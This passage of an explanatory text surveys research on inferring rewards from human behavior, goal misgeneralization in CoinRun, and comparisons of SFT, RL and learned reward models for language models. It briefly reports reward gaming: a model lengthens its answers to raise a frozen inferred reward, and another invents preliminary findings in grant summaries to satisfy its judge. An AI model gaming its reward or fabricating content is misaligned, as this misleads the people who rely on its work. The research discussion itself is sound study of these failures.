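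Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions that it can't get from observed behavior alone. Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. If Ann swears when she misses a flight, an assistant can reasonably assume that she didn't want to miss it. The 3-year-olds who left out an action after the demonstrator said "Oops" seem to have made a similar assumption.

Researchers have also tried to model mistakes directly. Skalse and Abate describe work that builds in known features of human behavior, such as attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, but found serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a more accurate model of behavior reduces the errors in the inferred reward, so an imperfect model might sometimes be good enough. But Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that a wrong assumption about a person's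 options can be catastrophic. An example of such an assumption is that the demonstrator who never noticed that the door opens chose to leave it shut.

A copied policy needs no theory of Ann's mistakes, but it keeps booking 40-minute connections.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a correct reward doesn't determine how a policy trained on it will behave. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the CoinRun game. They trained an agent on many levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

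Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor one over the other. The failure is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

In CoinRun, a planner that used the reward to choose a new route would have gone to the coin, but the agent had only its trained policy. Developers also usually deploy language models without the reward that trained them. One exception is best-of-$N$ selection, in which the model writes several answers and a reward model picks one, but errors in the reward model can then affect the choice directly.

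An assistant that infers a reward can therefore go wrong in two ways. It might infer that customers care only about price, or it might infer the right goal but train a policy that still chooses the cheapest flight.

### Fine-tuning when the rules change

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that these dynamics are known and deterministic. The main reason to expect a robot's reward to transfer is that a planner can combine it with new dynamics. That reason doesn't apply to writing text, where the requests and the rules they contain change but adding a token always works the same way.

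*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behavioral cloning on written answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two. In that study, a program checked and scored the answers, so the reward was not inferred from people.

In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It answered with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always included the current rule. Chu and colleagues started both methods from the same lightly fine-tuned model and gave them equal computing power.

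| Change in the test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, surroundings as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, surroundings as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities outside the training data | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

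SFT made the model worse in every test, and RL made it better, though only slightly when the card values changed. RL failed when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the model's rambling answers were impossible to score, and it couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The checker's comments between attempts also seem to have mattered. RL improved the model's score under the changed card rule by about 6 points when the model could check its answer ten times, but by only 0.5 points when it could check once.

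Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the fixed prompts, because a model can learn to ignore instructions that never vary during training. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When the prompt renamed the four moves, the fine-tuned model never succeeded. It succeeded 93 percent of the time if the program still accepted the old names, so it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instructions.

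Lin and colleagues then trained a model on prompts that gave the moves random names. They also added demonstrations that included worked reasoning.

| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 100% | 97% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 76% | 10% |

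Varied names fixed the problem with the instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed the worked reasoning. Combining the two matched or beat RL on most of the card tests. The comparison has weaknesses. In Sokoban, RL rewarded the model for matching an expert's move, so it was a form of imitation too. Lin and colleagues also used average test scores to choose which version of each model to report.

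Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suspected that earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. RL trained the model on eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while SFT normally trained it to copy one correct answer. RL raised the model's average score on reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT came close to this score when it used as many correct answers as RL had produced, and matched it when they added about 98,000 wrong attempts, perhaps because many of these contained useful steps. With the best mixture of data, SFT scored higher than RL. Hou and colleagues think much of the improvement came from the larger datasets including more of the rare solution methods.

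Researchers still disagree about whether RL generalizes better than SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that it does and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind this view used very different training conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked reasoning.

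The rebuttals refute the claim that SFT can only memorize. But Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model trained with RL on the same task, and 90 percent of Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from an RL-trained model. Copying preserved what these models had learned through RL, but someone first had to run RL with a checker, and no such checker exists for what a grieving customer would want.

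### Rewards learned from preferences

Swamy and colleagues studied rewards learned from people's comparisons of answers. A developer can train a policy directly on the comparisons, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), or can first train a reward model and then optimize a policy for it. The second route can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, both routes lead to the same policy if the reward models can represent exactly the scores

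$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_h \log \pi(a_h|s_h)$$

where $\xi$ is a complete answer and $\pi$ is any policy the developer could train.

In practice, the indirect route worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize text, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimizer for both routes. On the indirect route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, and training used the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the summaries from the model trained this way. Nearly tripling the number of texts for this training stage hardly helped, so extra training data probably doesn't explain the advantage.

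Their explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, a learner can infer from a few successful routes that reaching the exit matters, but a policy must learn which way to turn at every junction. If the reward is simple, the learner only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This is a modern version of Ng and Russell's argument that rewards are succinct. Consistent with this explanation, reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking summaries as larger ones. But the test summaries were of the same kind as those in training, so the experiment shows an advantage in learning from limited data, not in transfer.

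Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a closer comparison of the two kinds of reward. An *explicit* reward model calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of an answer. An *implicit* one uses the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training and $\beta$ a constant.

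Researchers trained an explicit and an implicit reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit model remained perfectly accurate, but the implicit model was right only 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. Training the implicit model had raised the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning.

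In larger tests with six language models, explicit rewards again carried over better to paraphrases and translations, but the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code. These tests measured only how well the models ranked answers, and the earlier retraining tests showed that accurate rankings don't guarantee good behavior after optimization.

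Razin and colleagues also dispute the explanation that implicit models are worse because they must learn to generate correct answers. They trained both kinds to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was 99.3 percent accurate, slightly better than the explicit one, but it couldn't produce a single correct route. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta$, a model that finds a correct route once in a billion attempts could learn to score every correct route above every incorrect one and still find one less than three times in a billion. This casts doubt on one possible reason for the gap between the two kinds of reward model, but it doesn't account for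 the better summaries.

### Rewards learned from example answers

Bou and colleagues inferred a reward from correct answers alone. As in AIRL, they trained a policy against a discriminator, but both were language models. They gave the discriminator, or judge, only the final answer and not the reasoning before it.

| Task | SFT on the same answers | RL with a checker | RL with the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
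| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Reaching a target number, in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The inferred reward worked about as well as the checker's or better, although Bou and colleagues trained longer with the inferred reward. SFT did very badly at multiplication, probably because the reference answers contained no working to copy. It was easily the best on molecular formulas, where reasoning may matter less. These tests used new problems but kept the same rules, so they don't show whether the inferred reward would still work after a rule change like the one in the card game.

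They also trained a model to write summaries of research grants from only the proposals' titles. Biomedical researchers who saw a generated summary next to a real one mistook the real one for the fake 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent before training. The generated summaries increasingly cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented. The judge had learned what successful applications look like, but a real applicant would also want the findings to be true.

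In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tested whether demonstrations contain more than a stated reward. They had GPT-5.1 write demonstration answers for adults and for children. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish these from a smaller model's answers, using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and used its score as the inferred reward. The stated reward was the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, ignoring ties.

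| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then stated reward | 73.8% | – |
| SFT, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With plenty of demonstrations, copying beat the inferred reward, and using both worked best. The stated reward made the copied policy worse, which suggests that the demonstrations contained something useful that the two scores missed. But this didn't hold for Gemma, a model from another family, which reached 75.9 percent with the stated reward after SFT and only 61.8 percent with the inferred reward. The demonstrations came from an AI model, so these results don't show how well the method recovers what people want.

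The inferred reward needed regular correction. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it, the model raised its score by writing longer answers. The average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate after SFT was only 58.1 percent. Updating the classifier during training prevented this, but each update compared the model's latest answers with demonstrations for the same audience. The researchers did not test an audience without demonstrations, such as teenagers, for which they would have had nothing to correct the reward against.
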